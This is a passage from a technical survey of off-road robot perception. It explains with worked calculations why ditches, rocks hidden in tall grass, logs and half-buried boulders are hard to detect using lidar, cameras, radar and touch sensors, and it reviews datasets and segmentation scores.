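Ditches are also rare, so the network can learn to predict a shallow dip where there might be a deep drop. Suppose that 2% of the hidden cells in the training maps contain a 1 m drop, the rest are level, and nothing in the surrounding ground distinguishes them. A network trained to minimise squared error would predict the average height, 2 cm below level, and a planner would route the robot straight over a dip that small. A predicted 2% probability of a 1 m drop would be more useful to the planner.

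Hines and colleagues want a robot to assume the best about unseen ground so that it moves closer to look. They warn that a network trained for accuracy might predict impassable drops that aren't there, and suggest training the network to be optimistic instead. That suits a slow robot that can stop at the edge, but a vehicle travelling at 10 m/s would have to act on the prediction before it could check it.

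Ground prediction has performed less well in tests at speed. In *Model Predictive Control for Aggressive Driving Over Uneven Terrain*, Han, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested a full-size off-road vehicle. They write that predicted ground surfaces are often noisy, inaccurate and too smooth because grass, bushes and rocks hide the real ground. Too much smoothing is particularly harmful here because it turns a sharp ditch into a shallow dip.

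### What looks like a ditch and what hides one

Any solid object casts a lidar shadow. If the sensor is 1.5 m above the ground, a rock 50 cm high and 10 m away hides the 5 m of ground behind it. Hines and colleagues' program places a virtual surface in such a shadow, which looks like a steep slope leading down from the rock. They leave this surface passable in the costmap so that the robot can plan a route behind the rock, but their planner could still penalise it as too steep. In a camera image, the shadow of a tree trunk can be just as misleading, because a dark band 1 m wide on the ground 10 m away covers the same 9 pixels as the ditch.

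Water often returns no lidar echo. Hines and colleagues' lidar software couldn't identify the beams that failed to return, so their map showed water as missing information instead of giving it a virtual surface. Dixit and colleagues' program checks the strength of the echoes around a hole in the map, and marks water if they are weak or a dry drop if they are normal. Wet mud also gives weak echoes, which helps the robot avoid places where it might sink, but Dixit and colleagues call this classification coarse. Very dark surfaces can cause missing returns as well, so a patch of black soil may leave a hole in the map even though the ground is level and firm.

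Grass on the near edge can hide the ditch completely. The line of sight to the far edge passes over the near edge at a height of $Hw/(R+w)$. For the 1 m ditch, that is 14 cm when the robot is 10 m away and 7 cm at 20 m. Taller grass hides the far edge, and if the far bank is grassy too, the two banks look like continuous grass. The army vehicles at Fort Knox made the reverse error when they mistook the end of the tall grass for a drop.

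### The US Army's test in 2020

In 2020 the US Army spent five weeks at Fort Carson, Colorado, testing experimental Robotic Combat Vehicles, which were old M113 troop carriers converted to run without a crew on board. According to Breaking Defense's *Robots & Puddles*, the vehicles were fairly good at detecting and driving around rocks, tree stumps and fallen logs. But their vision system could not handle potholes, ditches and puddles, because it could not estimate the depth of a hole, especially one full of water.

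Jeffery Langhout, who directed the Army's Ground Vehicle Systems Center, said none of their sensors could distinguish a little puddle from one eight feet deep. When a robot couldn't interpret something, a human operator had to look through its sensors and decide. Each robot needed two operators at the time, and the Army hoped to have one person control twelve robots by 2035. Frequent stops at puddles would make that difficult. Breaking Defense relied on what officers and soldiers said and gave no detection rates, so its account doesn't show how much the robots' ability to detect logs and ditches differed.

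Later measurements come from Han and colleagues' tests of a vehicle that normally drives at 7 to 10 m/s but usually has to slow to between 1 and 3 m/s for ditches. With the braking figures used here, slowing from 10 to 3 m/s takes about 20 m, and at that distance the 1 m ditch covers 2 pixels in the example camera's image.

The vehicle's maps reached 50 m in every direction, but the near bank often hid the slope beyond it. Han and colleagues compared the vehicle with an expert driver on three ditches, limiting the vehicle to 5 m/s for safety. On two of them, the angle of descent became visible only at the last moment and the vehicle braked sharply. The expert slowed much earlier because of prior knowledge of the ditch.

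False alarms were also a problem. A simpler controller, which judged ditches by shape alone, slowed for eight nonexistent ditches on a 2 km course and for six when it drove the course in reverse. Han and colleagues' controller uses the elevation map to estimate how hard the front wheels would press on the ground along each possible path. It penalises paths on which the wheels would lift off or land too hard, so the penalty depends on speed as well as shape. It had no false alarms on the course and one in reverse, where the vehicle began to stall on the crest of a hill and a person had to take over. On a 3 km course with many real ditches, neither controller had a false alarm, but the new one finished in 8 minutes 54 seconds and the simpler one in 11 minutes 22 seconds, because the new one slowed less for ditches that were safe to cross faster.

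### When a ditch is an obstacle

A small car can sometimes cross a ditch by going faster. An object that leaves the edge at 3 m/s falls 54 cm while it crosses a 1 m gap, but at 6 m/s it falls only 14 cm. Dixit and colleagues acknowledge that their terrain analysis is the same at every speed, so it cannot take advantage of this.

Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Jump for Off-road Navigation*, replace the single cost in each map cell with a cost that depends on the speed $v$:

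$$T(v) = A\,e^{-(v-\mu)^2/(2\sigma^2)}$$

Here $A$ is the highest cost, $\mu$ is the speed at which it occurs, and $\sigma$ sets how quickly the cost falls as speed moves away from $\mu$. This method is called Motion-Aware Traversability. For a ditch with $A = 0.9$, $\mu = 3$ m/s and $\sigma = 1$ m/s, the cost is 0.12 at 1 m/s, 0.9 at 3 m/s and 0.01 at 6 m/s. A vehicle could crawl through the ditch or jump across it, but should not enter at a moderate speed.

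To obtain training data, Zhao and colleagues drove over the same ground at several speeds. They scored each run on rollover risk (80% of the score), time (10%) and energy (10%). They fitted the curve to the scores at each position, then trained a network to predict the curve's three parameters from a lidar height map with 10 cm cells and a range of 40 m. Most of the training took place in simulation, followed by real runs at 0.5 to 6.5 m/s. Because the network predicts the whole curve at once, the planner can compare many speeds without running the network again.

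In simulation, they compared the system with a version that gave each place one fixed penalty. They tested both on a short ditch, a long ditch and a bump, at slow, moderate and fast settings. The fixed-penalty version always went round the obstacle. The new system went round the short ditch at the slow setting and jumped it at the other two. It crawled through the long ditch at the slow setting, went round it at the moderate setting and jumped it at the fast setting. On average, detours were 75% shorter, but the vehicle reached its goal only 4 to 6% sooner.

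They then tested a one-fifth-scale car on two real ditches, an artificial one with a metal fence beside it and a natural one filled with snow.

| Real ditch | Version | Detour | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial, with fence | Fixed cost | 1.54 m | 15.4 s |
| Artificial, with fence | Cost depends on speed | 0.49 m | 13.5 s |
| Natural, with snow | Fixed cost | 1.58 m | 5.0 s |
| Natural, with snow | Cost depends on speed | 0.09 m | 2.0 s |

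The car jumped both ditches and avoided the fence. When Zhao and colleagues changed the planner's settings to make the car drive slowly, it also went round the ditches. These results show the car can save time by jumping, but two ditches are too few to estimate how often a jump would fail. The system became too cautious when something completely blocked the lidar's view, so Zhao and colleagues suggest mounting the sensor higher.

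It is also unclear whether the strategy would suit a larger vehicle. Han and colleagues penalise any path on which the wheels leave the ground, because landing can bend or snap the suspension arms of their full-size vehicle and injure passengers.

To jump a ditch, a robot mainly needs to measure its width and assess the far bank, whereas crawling through it requires the depth and slope. Width is easier to see from a distance, but it is still uncertain. With the example camera 1.5 m up, a one-pixel error in the far edge's position changes the estimated width by about 10 cm at 10 m and 40 cm at 20 m. A vehicle that starts accelerating towards a ditch from 20 m away may detect at 10 m that the ditch is too wide to jump. With the braking figures used here, it can still stop from there only if it is travelling at about 6.4 m/s or less.

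## Judging tall grass and what it hides

A robot may mistake tall grass it could push through for a wall, or it may drive into grass that hides a rock, a stump, a hole, an animal or a person. The army vehicles of 1999 made the first mistake when they steered round clumps of high grass. *Augmenting Traversability Maps with Ultra-Wideband Radar to Enhance Obstacle Detection* (Ahtiainen, Peynot and colleagues, 2013) describes how robots that detect obstacles only by shape also avoid small tussocks they could easily drive through. Phil Osteen, an army researcher, says in the Army Research Laboratory's *Research advances autonomous off-road navigation* (2021) that tall grass may hide obstacles and holes.

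No single height limit lets a robot drive through tall grass and also keeps it off the rocks hidden there. Suppose a meadow of 80 cm grass contains rocks 30 cm high. With a limit of 30 cm, the robot avoids the whole meadow, while a limit of 1 m lets it drive anywhere, including over the rocks. Limits in between fail too, because the lidar mostly measures the tops of the grass, which are 80 cm up whether there is level soil, a rock or a hole beneath them. The robot needs estimates of how strongly the plants will resist it and how high the load-bearing surface is, which is the ground that supports the vehicle.

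### Counting the beams that get through

Grass has gaps and a rock doesn't, so the share of lidar beams that pass through is a useful clue. The software divides space into small cubes, as Hines and colleagues' program does near ditches. For each cube, it counts the beams that stopped inside, $n_s$, and the beams that passed through, $n_p$, and calculates

$$s = \frac{n_s}{n_s + n_p}$$

If 100 beams enter a 20 cm cube of grass and 30 stop there, the fraction stopped, $s$, is 0.3. If the cube contains the face of a boulder, perhaps 95 stop and $s$ is 0.95. A planner could treat every cube with $s$ above 0.6 as solid.

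This works less well at a distance. With beams 0.35° apart in both directions, only two or three per scan enter a 20 cm cube at 21.7 m. If two beams enter a cube of the same grass, both stop there 9% of the time, making the cube look solid. Thin objects cause the opposite mistake, because a steel post 3 cm wide stops only about 15% of the beams that cross a 20 cm cube, half as many as the grass does.

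A rock inside the grass is harder to detect than one in the open, because the beam has to get through the grass in front of it. If the lidar is at height $H$ and aims at the top of a rock of height $r$ at distance $Z$, the beam travels through grass of height $g$ for a length

$$\ell = Z\,\frac{g - r}{H - r}$$

If the grass is 80 cm tall, a beam from a sensor 1.5 m above the ground passes through 4.2 m of it to reach the top of a 30 cm rock 10 m away. The table shows what share of beams reach the top of the rock in sparse and dense grass. Each 20 cm of sparse grass stops 5% of the beams that enter it, and each 20 cm of dense grass stops 30%.

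| Distance to the rock | Grass in the way | Beams that reach it, sparse grass | Beams that reach it, dense grass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 m | 1.3 m | 73% | 11% |
| 5 m | 2.1 m | 59% | 2% |
| 10 m | 4.2 m | 34% | 0.06% |
| 21.7 m | 9.0 m | 10% | almost none |

Without grass, about 24 beams per scan would hit a rock 30 cm wide at 10 m. In the sparse grass, up to eight still do, which may be enough to detect it. In the dense grass, one beam reaches the rock about every 70 scans. At ten scans a second, that takes seven seconds, and a robot moving at 6 m/s would reach the rock in less than two. Lidars that record several echoes per pulse do somewhat better. The count of stopped beams is probably most useful for estimating how far the lidar can see into a particular patch of grass.

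Measurements from a real forest show a milder effect on tree trunks, which are much easier targets. For *Viking Hill Dataset*, Kubelka, Kotlyar and colleagues (2026) drove a wheeled robot through the same Swedish woodland in May and June 2024. By June the undergrowth often reached above the robot's sensors. The average intersection over union (IoU) of a neural network that classified the lidar points fell from 65% in May to 58% in June for trunks less than 45 cm thick, and from 62% to 47% for trunks between 45 and 70 cm thick. Kubelka and colleagues think the taller vegetation may be the reason.

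The same network scored 61% on rocks, but this is weak evidence of how well it detects hidden rocks. People had labelled only what they could distinguish in a lidar map of the site. A rock that no beam reached had no label, so missing it could not lower the score.

### Recognising the plant

Grass and rock also scatter lidar points differently. A program can measure how widely the points in a small neighbourhood spread in three perpendicular directions. On the face of a rock, the spread might be 8 cm, 7 cm and 1 cm, because the points lie on a thin sheet. In grass, it might be 8 cm, 7 cm and 6 cm. A thin stem gives one large value and two small ones.

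The calculation needs perhaps a dozen points to be meaningful, but a bare 30 cm rock at 21.7 m returns only about five. Range noise of 2 or 3 cm also makes a small rock look fuzzier than it is. Tech Briefs' *Ladar system identifies obstacles partly hidden by grass* describes a simpler system that sweeps a thin laser beam in a horizontal plane just above the ground and uses software to separate grass from obstacles by the geometry of the readings. It can only work on obstacles that some of the beam reaches. A bush scatters points much as grass does, so neither method shows whether the robot can push through.

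Living plants also have a distinctive colour outside the range of human vision. Leaves absorb red light for photosynthesis and reflect much of the near-infrared light just beyond it. A camera that records both can compute an index for each pixel from the two reflectances:

$$\text{NDVI} = \frac{\text{NIR} - \text{red}}{\text{NIR} + \text{red}}$$

Green grass that reflects 50% of near-infrared light and 5% of red has an index of 0.82. A grey rock that reflects 25% and 20% has an index of 0.11. Dead grass has lost its chlorophyll and absorbs less red light, so if it reflects 35% and 25%, its index is 0.17, close to the rock's. The method therefore works best in spring and can fail in a dry August meadow. Living bushes and moss on boulders also have a high index.

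Semantic segmentation can use leaf shape, texture and surroundings as well as colour. The clearest historical example is a semantic map that Maturana, Chou and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon tested in 2017 and described in *Real-time Semantic Mapping for Autonomous Off-Road Navigation*. They trained a network on images from trails in Pennsylvania and Ohio and ran it on an all-terrain vehicle. The software projected the network's labels onto a grid with 25 cm cells. A simple planner chose among 30 curved paths, adding 1 point for each cell of trail, 0.1 for each cell of grass and nothing for any other class. The vehicle stayed on the trail where possible but drove through grass when necessary. It completed several trails, including ones with grass in the middle, that had been too hard for an earlier system using lidar alone.

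If a label list contains only "vegetation", the planner has to treat a bush like grass. Maturana and colleagues therefore divided plants into traversable grass, low vegetation that the vehicle could not cross, and high vegetation. Their networks learned this distinction poorly, with an IoU of 64% to 72% for traversable grass but only 24% to 28% for the impassable low plants. During one drive, the software mistook a large bush for grass and a person had to intervene. The newer lidar network in Sweden scored 52% on bushes and small trees, lower than on trunks, canopy or ground, and Kubelka and colleagues suspect that it mistook bushes for trees. The two studies used different sensors, places and classes, so it is impossible to tell from these scores how much the technique has improved.

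High average scores can also hide the failure that matters most. On another set of off-road images, one of the Carnegie Mellon networks scored 89% with classes weighted by frequency, but 5% on obstacles. The network mostly missed obstacles because they covered about a thousandth as many pixels as other classes. In the Swedish dataset, lidar scored 98% on a single "ground or grass" class. A network can get that score without estimating how far the soil lies below the tips of the grass.

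The Carnegie Mellon map also kept only one class per cell, so a cell with a rock in grass had to be labeled either grass or obstacle. The software combined successive images by adding up the logarithm of the odds for each class. Suppose ten images each give a cell a 60% probability of grass and 30% of obstacle. The total for grass rises to 4.1 and the total for obstacle falls to −8.5. Grass now looks almost certain, although ten views of the same grass tops provide no new evidence about the rock.

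Even a network that labelled every pixel of grass correctly would leave this problem unsolved. Suppose a meadow has one dangerous hidden rock per 1,000 m², and a robot 80 cm wide drives 1 km through it without covering the same ground twice. It would sweep 800 m² and have about a 55% chance of hitting at least one rock.

### Estimating the ground underneath

The simplest way to find the load-bearing surface is to use the lowest measurement in each map cell. *Online Adaptive Traversability Estimation through Interaction for Unstructured, Densely Vegetated Environments* (2025) uses the lowest 10 cm cube that contains lidar points, with a height limit so that a branch overhead can't count as ground. Clutter leaves many cells with no measurements, and the software fills them with the average of their neighbours. In the dense meadow described above, hardly any beam reaches the soil at 10 m, so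 the lowest measurement there would usually be partway up the grass. *TravSUITE* (2026) calls the lowest-point assumption unreliable because of noise and hidden ground.

*TravSUITE* uses a Markov random field instead. This is a grid of unknown heights in which the software looks for the surface that best fits both the measurements and the neighbouring cells. In a simplified version, the lowest return in one cell is 40 cm up, the ground in the two cells beside it is at 0, and the measurement gets a fifth of the weight of each neighbour. The height with the smallest weighted squared error is

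$$h = \frac{0.2 \times 40}{0.2 + 1 + 1} \approx 3.6 \text{ cm}$$

This correction is good if the return came from grass, but if it came from the top of a rock, the software now underestimates the rock's height.

More than twenty years ago, a Carnegie Mellon vehicle was already learning such corrections as it drove. *Learning Predictions of the Load-Bearing Surface for Autonomous Rough-Terrain Navigation in Vegetation* (Wellington and Stentz, 2003) describes how the vehicle predicted the ground height ahead from features of its lidar points. When it drove over the spot, it measured the true height and updated the model. The model gave the most weight to past examples that resembled the new one. If the soil had been 75 cm below the tips of similar grass before, the model would predict roughly the same depth. Predictions improved with experience and adapted when conditions changed.

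*Interacting Markov Random Fields for Simultaneous Terrain Modeling and Obstacle Detection* (Wellington, Courville and Stentz, 2005) added the assumptions that ground is smooth and that neighbouring plants have similar heights. If the tops of the grass rise by 20 cm over a few metres, the model attributes the rise to the soil. *A Generative Model of Terrain for Autonomous Navigation in Vegetation* (Wellington, Courville and Stentz, 2006) reports that this improved both ground estimates and obstacle detection in farm tests, even under dense vegetation. But a rock lower than the grass may not change the height of the tips, so the assumption about plant heights doesn't help to find it.

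Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Seeing Through the Grass*, applied the idea to ANYmal, a four-legged robot. They fitted a smooth surface through the points where its feet had touched the ground, then projected that surface back into the camera images recorded as the robot approached. This gave the network the true distance to the ground at many pixels without anyone measuring it. People also marked rigid obstacles in 300 images so that the network would estimate the ground beneath grass without also removing tree trunks. Without these marks, the network's mean IoU for distinguishing rigid obstacles from grass fell from 89% to 46%.

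On a grassy test route, the typical error of the elevation map was 18.3 cm with raw lidar points and 13.3 cm with corrected ones. Li and colleagues call this an improvement of about 48%, but their figures show a 27% reduction in error. Ordinary smoothing reduced the error by 7%. The remaining 13 cm is close to the height of the 15 cm log in the earlier examples. The map reached about 4 m in front of the robot. Using the earlier braking figures, a wheeled vehicle could stop within that distance from about 3.6 m/s. Overexposure caused large errors when the robot walked out of the shade of trees, and Li and colleagues warn that other plant species and seasons may also reduce accuracy.

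Tracked robots have since provided similar training data. *ProTerrain* (2025) uses the paths of two tracked robots through tall grass, mud and undergrowth to estimate the height of the supporting ground. All these methods learn mainly from places that a robot managed to cross. The training data rarely include the ground height where grass hid a boulder, because the robot stopped there or a person steered around it. The network therefore learns what usually lies under grass but sees few examples of the hidden obstacles that damage the vehicle.

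### Looking through with radar

Radio waves pass through grass more easily when their wavelength is long compared with the blades. At 2.2 GHz the wavelength is about 14 cm. Kubelka and colleagues report that, at this frequency, Matthies and colleagues located a tree trunk behind 2 m of dense undergrowth. This is the strongest evidence here that a sensor can detect a solid object through vegetation, but the radar had to take a series of measurements while moving along a set path, and everything else in the scene had to stay still.

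The reason is that long waves give poor directional detail. The width of a radar beam in radians is roughly the wavelength divided by the width of the antenna. At 2.2 GHz an antenna 1 m wide produces a beam about 1.4 m across at a distance of 10 m, too wide to place a small rock. Moving the antenna sideways and combining the echoes imitates a much wider antenna. Distance is easier to measure. Ultra-wideband radar spreads its signal over a wide range of frequencies, and the smallest gap in distance it can resolve is

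$$\Delta R = \frac{c}{2B}$$

where $c$ is the speed of light and $B$ is the bandwidth. With a bandwidth of 1 GHz, the gap is 15 cm.

Several groups have tried to fit such a radar to a vehicle. Ahtiainen and colleagues added ultra-wideband radar to a lidar map so that the robot could tell foliage from solid obstacles. *Ultra-wideband imaging radar to reveal obstacles concealed in vegetation* (Sun, Cho and colleagues, 2014) used two transmitting antennas to sharpen the image from side to side. *Imaging radar for navigation and surveillance on an autonomous unmanned ground vehicle* (Gusland, Torvik and colleagues, 2019) describes a radar the group built for a Norwegian military research vehicle. Kubelka and colleagues report that objects behind tall grass appeared as bright spots in experiments by Gusland's group, but the image did not show what the objects were.

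Most radars on today's robots were designed for cars and work at much higher frequencies. *Radar-Only Off-Road Local Navigation* (2023) states that radar at 77 to 81 GHz can pass through low-density vegetation. But its waves are only about 4 mm long, so a blade of grass is no longer small compared with them.

The Swedish forest tests compared a modern imaging radar with lidar. In the June cases where a camera-based detector missed a trunk within 10 m, the lidar network labelled at least 70% of the trunk's points correctly 78% of the time, compared with 36% for the radar network. Few trunks within 10 m stood behind a bush, so this was not a hard test of seeing through plants. Radar could detect trunks beyond 30 m, where the lidar no longer reached.

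Radar scored 0% on rocks, even after the software merged five scans. This doesn't prove that radar can't detect rocks, because they made up only 0.12% of the labelled points, and a network can easily fail to learn so rare a class. Still, a car radar can't be expected to find rocks in grass without much more training data. Wet grass is another problem because it reflects radio waves and may mask the echo of a dry stump.

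### Measuring resistance by touch

The surest way to learn how strongly a plant resists is to push it. Khizar, Laconte and colleagues (2025), in *Feeling the Force*, stretched a wire 44 cm long across the front of a robot, 16 cm above the ground. A spring holds the wire at a constant tension $T$ of 2.2 N. When a plant pushes the wire back, a sensor measures how much extra wire has unwound, and from this the software calculates the force. For a single stem at the middle of a wire of length $L$, pushed back by a distance $y$,

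$$F = \frac{2Ty}{\sqrt{(L/2)^2 + y^2}}$$

A force of 3 N pushes the wire back about 20 cm. However far the wire stretches, $F$ can't exceed $2T$, which is 4.4 N, roughly the weight of 450 g.

Khizar and colleagues drove the robot at 1 m/s through one example each of three kinds of plant. A sapling resisted with about 3 N before it yielded, a shrub with about 4 N, and a patch of dense grass with up to 4.3 N. A planner that ranked these plants by name would probably have ranked the grass as the least resistant. However, the grass and shrub readings are close to the sensor's limit, and they report that mature shrubs and small trees often exceed it. They plan to add stiffer wires and a bumper for larger plants. The wire can also tangle, and a 12 cm rock would pass beneath it undetected, although it could hit the underside of a vehicle like AlphaTruck.

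A robot that relies on touch detects an obstacle only on contact. With the usual braking figures, it can travel at no more than about 0.36 m/s if it must stop within 20 cm of first contact, so deliberately probing a suspicious patch is slow. Force measurements from contact may be more useful as training data. Khizar and colleagues cite Goodin and colleagues (2024), who recorded the force on a vehicle's push bar together with lidar and camera data and trained a model to predict that force. A robot with such a model could estimate a shrub's resistance before reaching it, but the estimate still wouldn't account for a stump hidden inside.

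### Animals and people in the grass

A robot that judges obstacles only by resistance could run over an animal, because an animal yields to the vehicle much as a plant does. Thermal cameras can detect animals without contact. *Ambient awareness for agricultural robotic vehicles* (2021) recommends them for detecting people and animals in cluttered surroundings. The project it describes combined thermal and stereo cameras in farm fields to cope with shade and direct sunlight.

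A thermal camera can't see through leaves. Suppose an animal's coat is at 30 °C, the grass is at 15 °C, and gaps in the grass expose a fifth of the animal. A pixel that falls entirely within the animal's outline will appear about 3 °C warmer than the surrounding grass, which a thermal camera can measure easily. That difference disappears if the grass also reaches 30 °C, as it may on a sunny afternoon, or if the grass hides the animal completely, whatever the time of day.

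Robotic lawnmowers have trouble detecting small animals even on short grass. In *Wildlife Conservation at a Garden Level* (2021), Rasmussen and colleagues tested 18 models on dead hedgehogs. Every model had to touch a hedgehog to detect it, and none detected young ones weighing less than 200 g. In a follow-up, *Testing the Impact of Robotic Lawn Mowers on European Hedgehogs* (2024), the team tested 19 models, and all but one had to touch the animal to detect it. Some models caused no injury, and the team used the results to design a standard safety test. These trials used garden machines, so they don't show how often a vehicle with lidar and thermal cameras would find a hedgehog in a meadow.

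### What no sensor settles from a distance

In the dense grass of the earlier example, up to about 29 lidar beams per scan reach the 30 cm rock from 3 m away, giving the lidar a fair chance of detecting it. With the usual braking figures, a vehicle can stop in that distance only if it is travelling at 3 m/s or less. At 10 m, lidar and cameras show only grass, a learned model predicts ordinary soil, and no radar test described here has shown that a moving vehicle can reliably detect a rock that low.

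A hole under the same grass is even harder to detect. Beams must pass through the full depth of the grass and continue below ground level, and there is no solid object to give radar an extra echo. A person lying still in closed grass on a hot afternoon may be as hard to find as the rock. A robot may see every leaf on the outside of a thick shrub but be unable to tell whether there is a stump in the middle until it makes contact.

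## Recognising fallen trees, logs and half-buried rocks

A log can be hard to recognise even in the open, because fallen trees vary so much in shape. One may be a bare trunk and another a tangle of branches, and a tree that fell years ago may look like a mossy ridge or a dark line among dead leaves. A network has to learn all of these as a single class, and the people who label its training images have to decide what belongs in it.

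*WildScenes* (2023), a dataset recorded in natural environments, defines logs as large branches lying on the ground. A separate tree trunk class covers the main body of every tree and its clearly visible branches, and foliage is a third class. A recently fallen tree with its leaves still on could reasonably get all three labels. The dataset also contains about 32 times as many trunk pixels as log pixels, so a network trained on it learns bark mostly from standing trees. Labelling a fallen trunk as a tree trunk is harmless because the planner avoids both trunks and logs, but if the network labels the fallen crown as foliage, the planner may try to push through it.

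*Expanding Ground Vehicle Autonomy into Unstructured, Off-Road Environments* (2024), an opinion article from the US Army Engineer Research and Development Center, argues for broader labels such as "path" and "non-path". Bushes, trees and rocks blend into each other, so people can't mark their borders consistently to the pixel. The article concedes that broad labels may erase small differences that affect safety, and suggests training on broad classes first and refining them later. A heavy vehicle that could drive over some logs needs those finer distinctions more than a small robot that must avoid every log.

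### A dark line on the ground

The British Army has bought robots from Mike McGinty's company, Digital Concepts Engineering, according to *Robot Tempur Otonom Dikembangkan*. McGinty lists a hole, a log, a burn mark, a shadow, a crocodile and a person, all of which can appear in a single image as dark strips of the same length and width. Height distinguishes some of them, because a burn mark and a shadow are flat, a log rises above the ground and a hole goes below it.

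That height is harder to measure from farther away. Suppose the two example cameras, mounted 12 cm apart and 1 m above flat ground, are pointed at a flat burn mark and a log 15 cm high. At 10 m, a matching error of half a pixel can make the log appear 9 cm high and the burn mark 6 cm high, so the robot can still tell them apart. At 20 m, the same error can make the log appear 2 cm high and the burn mark 12 cm high. A vehicle that can't decide until it is 10 m away is again limited to about 6.4 m/s.

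A log, a crocodile and a person lying down can be about the same height, so a robot can't use height to tell them apart. A small robot can treat all three as solid obstacles and go round them. A vehicle big enough to drive over logs has a harder recognition problem, because it must reliably distinguish logs from people.

### Rocks that show only their tops

The visible part of a half-buried rock gives little idea of its size. If a round boulder of radius $R$ sticks out of the soil by a height $h$, its width at ground level is

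$$w = 2\sqrt{2Rh - h^2}$$

A round boulder 60 cm across with 15 cm showing is 52 cm wide at the surface. A mound of loose soil with the same shape would look identical in an elevation map, but a wheel flattens the mound and stops against the boulder. A loose stone 15 cm across is as tall as the exposed part of the boulder, but it weighs about 5 kg rather than about 300 kg, so a heavy vehicle may push it aside.

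Colour could separate rock from soil, but moss and leaves often cover the rock. *The GOOSE Dataset for Perception in Unstructured Environments* (2023) has 64 fine-grained classes and groups moss, leaves, low grass and high grass as "drivable vegetation". If a network labels a mossy boulder as moss, it is right about the visible material, but the planner will treat the boulder as drivable ground. Annotators can prevent this by labelling the object instead of its covering, provided they notice the boulder in the image.

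Partial cover also breaks up the outline of a log. Suppose grass hides all of a 2 m log except 20 cm at each end and 20 cm in the middle. The log then appears in the camera image as three stone-sized objects with 70 cm gaps between them, and a robot 60 cm wide might try to drive through one of the gaps. To avoid this, the software has to infer from the pieces' alignment that they are parts of one object, but it would then mistake three stones in a row for a log.

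### Hanging trunks and thin branches

An elevation map stores one height per cell, so it can't represent a trunk with open space beneath it. Suppose a fallen tree rests against another, and its trunk crosses the path with its underside 1.2 m above the ground and its top at 1.5 m. If each cell stores its highest point, the trunk appears as a wall, and a robot 1 m tall turns back from a gap it could fit through. If each cell stores its lowest point, the map shows clear ground, and a robot 1.4 m tall drives into the trunk.

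*Off-Road Navigation via Implicit Neural Representation of Terrain Traversability* (Jia, Li and How, 2025) describes a system called TRAIL, whose training data separate the ground from overhangs. A program sorts the lidar points in each cell by height and finds the first gap larger than a set threshold. It treats everything above the gap as a ceiling and the highest point below it as the top of the ground. With a 50 cm threshold, points at 0, 4, 120 and 150 cm give a ground height of 4 cm and a ceiling at 120 cm. If the underside of a fallen trunk were only 30 cm up, the program would count the trunk as ground, which is the safer mistake for most vehicles.

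Jia and colleagues train the network to predict the ceiling as well as the ground, but they use the ceiling only in training, to stop overhanging branches from raising the ground estimate. Their planner doesn't check headroom, so a taller robot would need that check added.

Sensors can miss thin branches entirely. At 5 m, a horizontal branch 2 cm thick is less than 3 pixels high in the example camera's image. Lidar beams 0.35° apart are about 3 cm apart at that distance, so a single scan has roughly a two in three chance of hitting the branch, falling to one in three at 10 m. A robot that has detected a fallen trunk and planned a path close to it can therefore still get caught on branches that stick out from the trunk.

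A two-wheeled robot that the RAI Institute and ETH Zurich sent down a mountain-bike trail in 2026 also had trouble with narrow obstacles. According to Chip.pl's *Rower pokonał kamienie, korzenie i zakręty. Rowerzysty na nim nie było* (2026), the robot used a camera, lidar and the vision foundation model DINOv3 to build a map 15 m square, which it updated 30 times a second. The map recorded the height of each part of the ground and whether the robot classed it as trail. The robot covered 946 m at an average of 11.7 km/h over six successful runs, which were chosen from 79 field attempts. Chip.pl lists missed narrow obstacles, misread vegetation and loss of grip on dry gravel among the robot's problems, but doesn't say how many attempts each one spoiled.

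With the braking figures used here, an ordinary vehicle would need about 7 m to stop from the robot's top speed of 18.7 km/h (5.2 m/s). A map 15 m square centred on the robot reaches 7.5 m ahead, so the robot would have to detect a branch almost as soon as the branch came within range.

### Boxes around long objects

The upright boxes that object detectors draw fit a car well but not a diagonal log. If a log is 200 pixels long and 10 pixels thick and lies at 45° in the image, the smallest upright box around it is about 148 pixels square, and the log fills 9% of that box. A planner that treats the whole box as blocked may rule out a good route round the end of the log.

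Boxes can also cause a detector to miss a fallen tree that lies beside another. Detectors usually discard one of two boxes that overlap heavily, on the assumption that both describe the same object. If a second log lies parallel to the first, 40 pixels to the right, their boxes have an IoU of 58%. At the common limit of 50%, the detector discards one box and misses that log. Rotated boxes fit better, but they still can't follow a bent trunk or a branching crown. Semantic segmentation avoids boxes, but its results are harder to score for thin objects.

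### Scores for logs and rocks

RUGD and RELLIS-3D are two widely used sets of labelled off-road images. In the first tests on RELLIS-3D, reported in *RELLIS-3D Dataset* (2020), the four classes with the lowest IoU were logs, poles, water and buildings, which also had the fewest labels.

More recent results on the same images often combine classes, so logs no longer have their own score. *Terrain-Enhanced Resolution-aware Refinement Attention for Off-Road Segmentation* (2025) and *A Cross-Scale Decoder with Token Refinement for Off-Road Semantic Segmentation* (2026) both reduce the labels to six groups. In the second paper, the "bumpy" group contains rock and rock bed in RUGD but mud and rubble in RELLIS-3D. OCRNet, an established network the paper uses for comparison, scored 28% on that group in RELLIS-3D, compared with an average of 67% across all six. The low score suggests that OCRNet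 handles mud and rubble poorly, but it doesn't measure performance on boulders.

*WildOS* (2026), which describes a robot system for finding objects outdoors, goes further and reduces RUGD to two classes. It counts dirt, sand, grass, asphalt, gravel, mulch, rock bed and concrete as safe, and everything else as unsafe. Its network doesn't have to tell a log from a rock, since both are unsafe, but it must tell a rock from a rock bed, which is safe. The six-group scheme puts rock and rock bed together. Two networks trained on the same pictures, one under each scheme, can therefore label a stony stream bed differently even if each has learned its labels perfectly.

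Combining classes is reasonable if the planner would react to them in the same way. For a small robot, for example, confusing a log with a rock of the same height doesn't matter. But a combined score can hide a network's failure to detect one of the classes. If an "obstacle" group contains 99,000 pixels of trees and poles and 1,000 pixels of logs, a network that labels every tree and pole correctly but misses every log still scores 99% on the group.

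*DesertFormer* (2026) does report logs separately, on images of desert terrain with ten classes. The table gives five of them.

| Class | IoU | Share of pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Sky | 98.2% | 37.84% |
| Trees | 85.7% | 4.07% |
| Rocks | 53.2% | 1.21% |
| Logs | 52.0% | 0.07% |
| Ground clutter | 40.2% | 4.23% |

Rarity alone can't explain the low scores. Ground clutter covers 60 times as many pixels as logs and still scores lower, perhaps because its shape varies even more. These figures come from one desert dataset, so they don't predict how well the network would recognise mossy logs in a wood.

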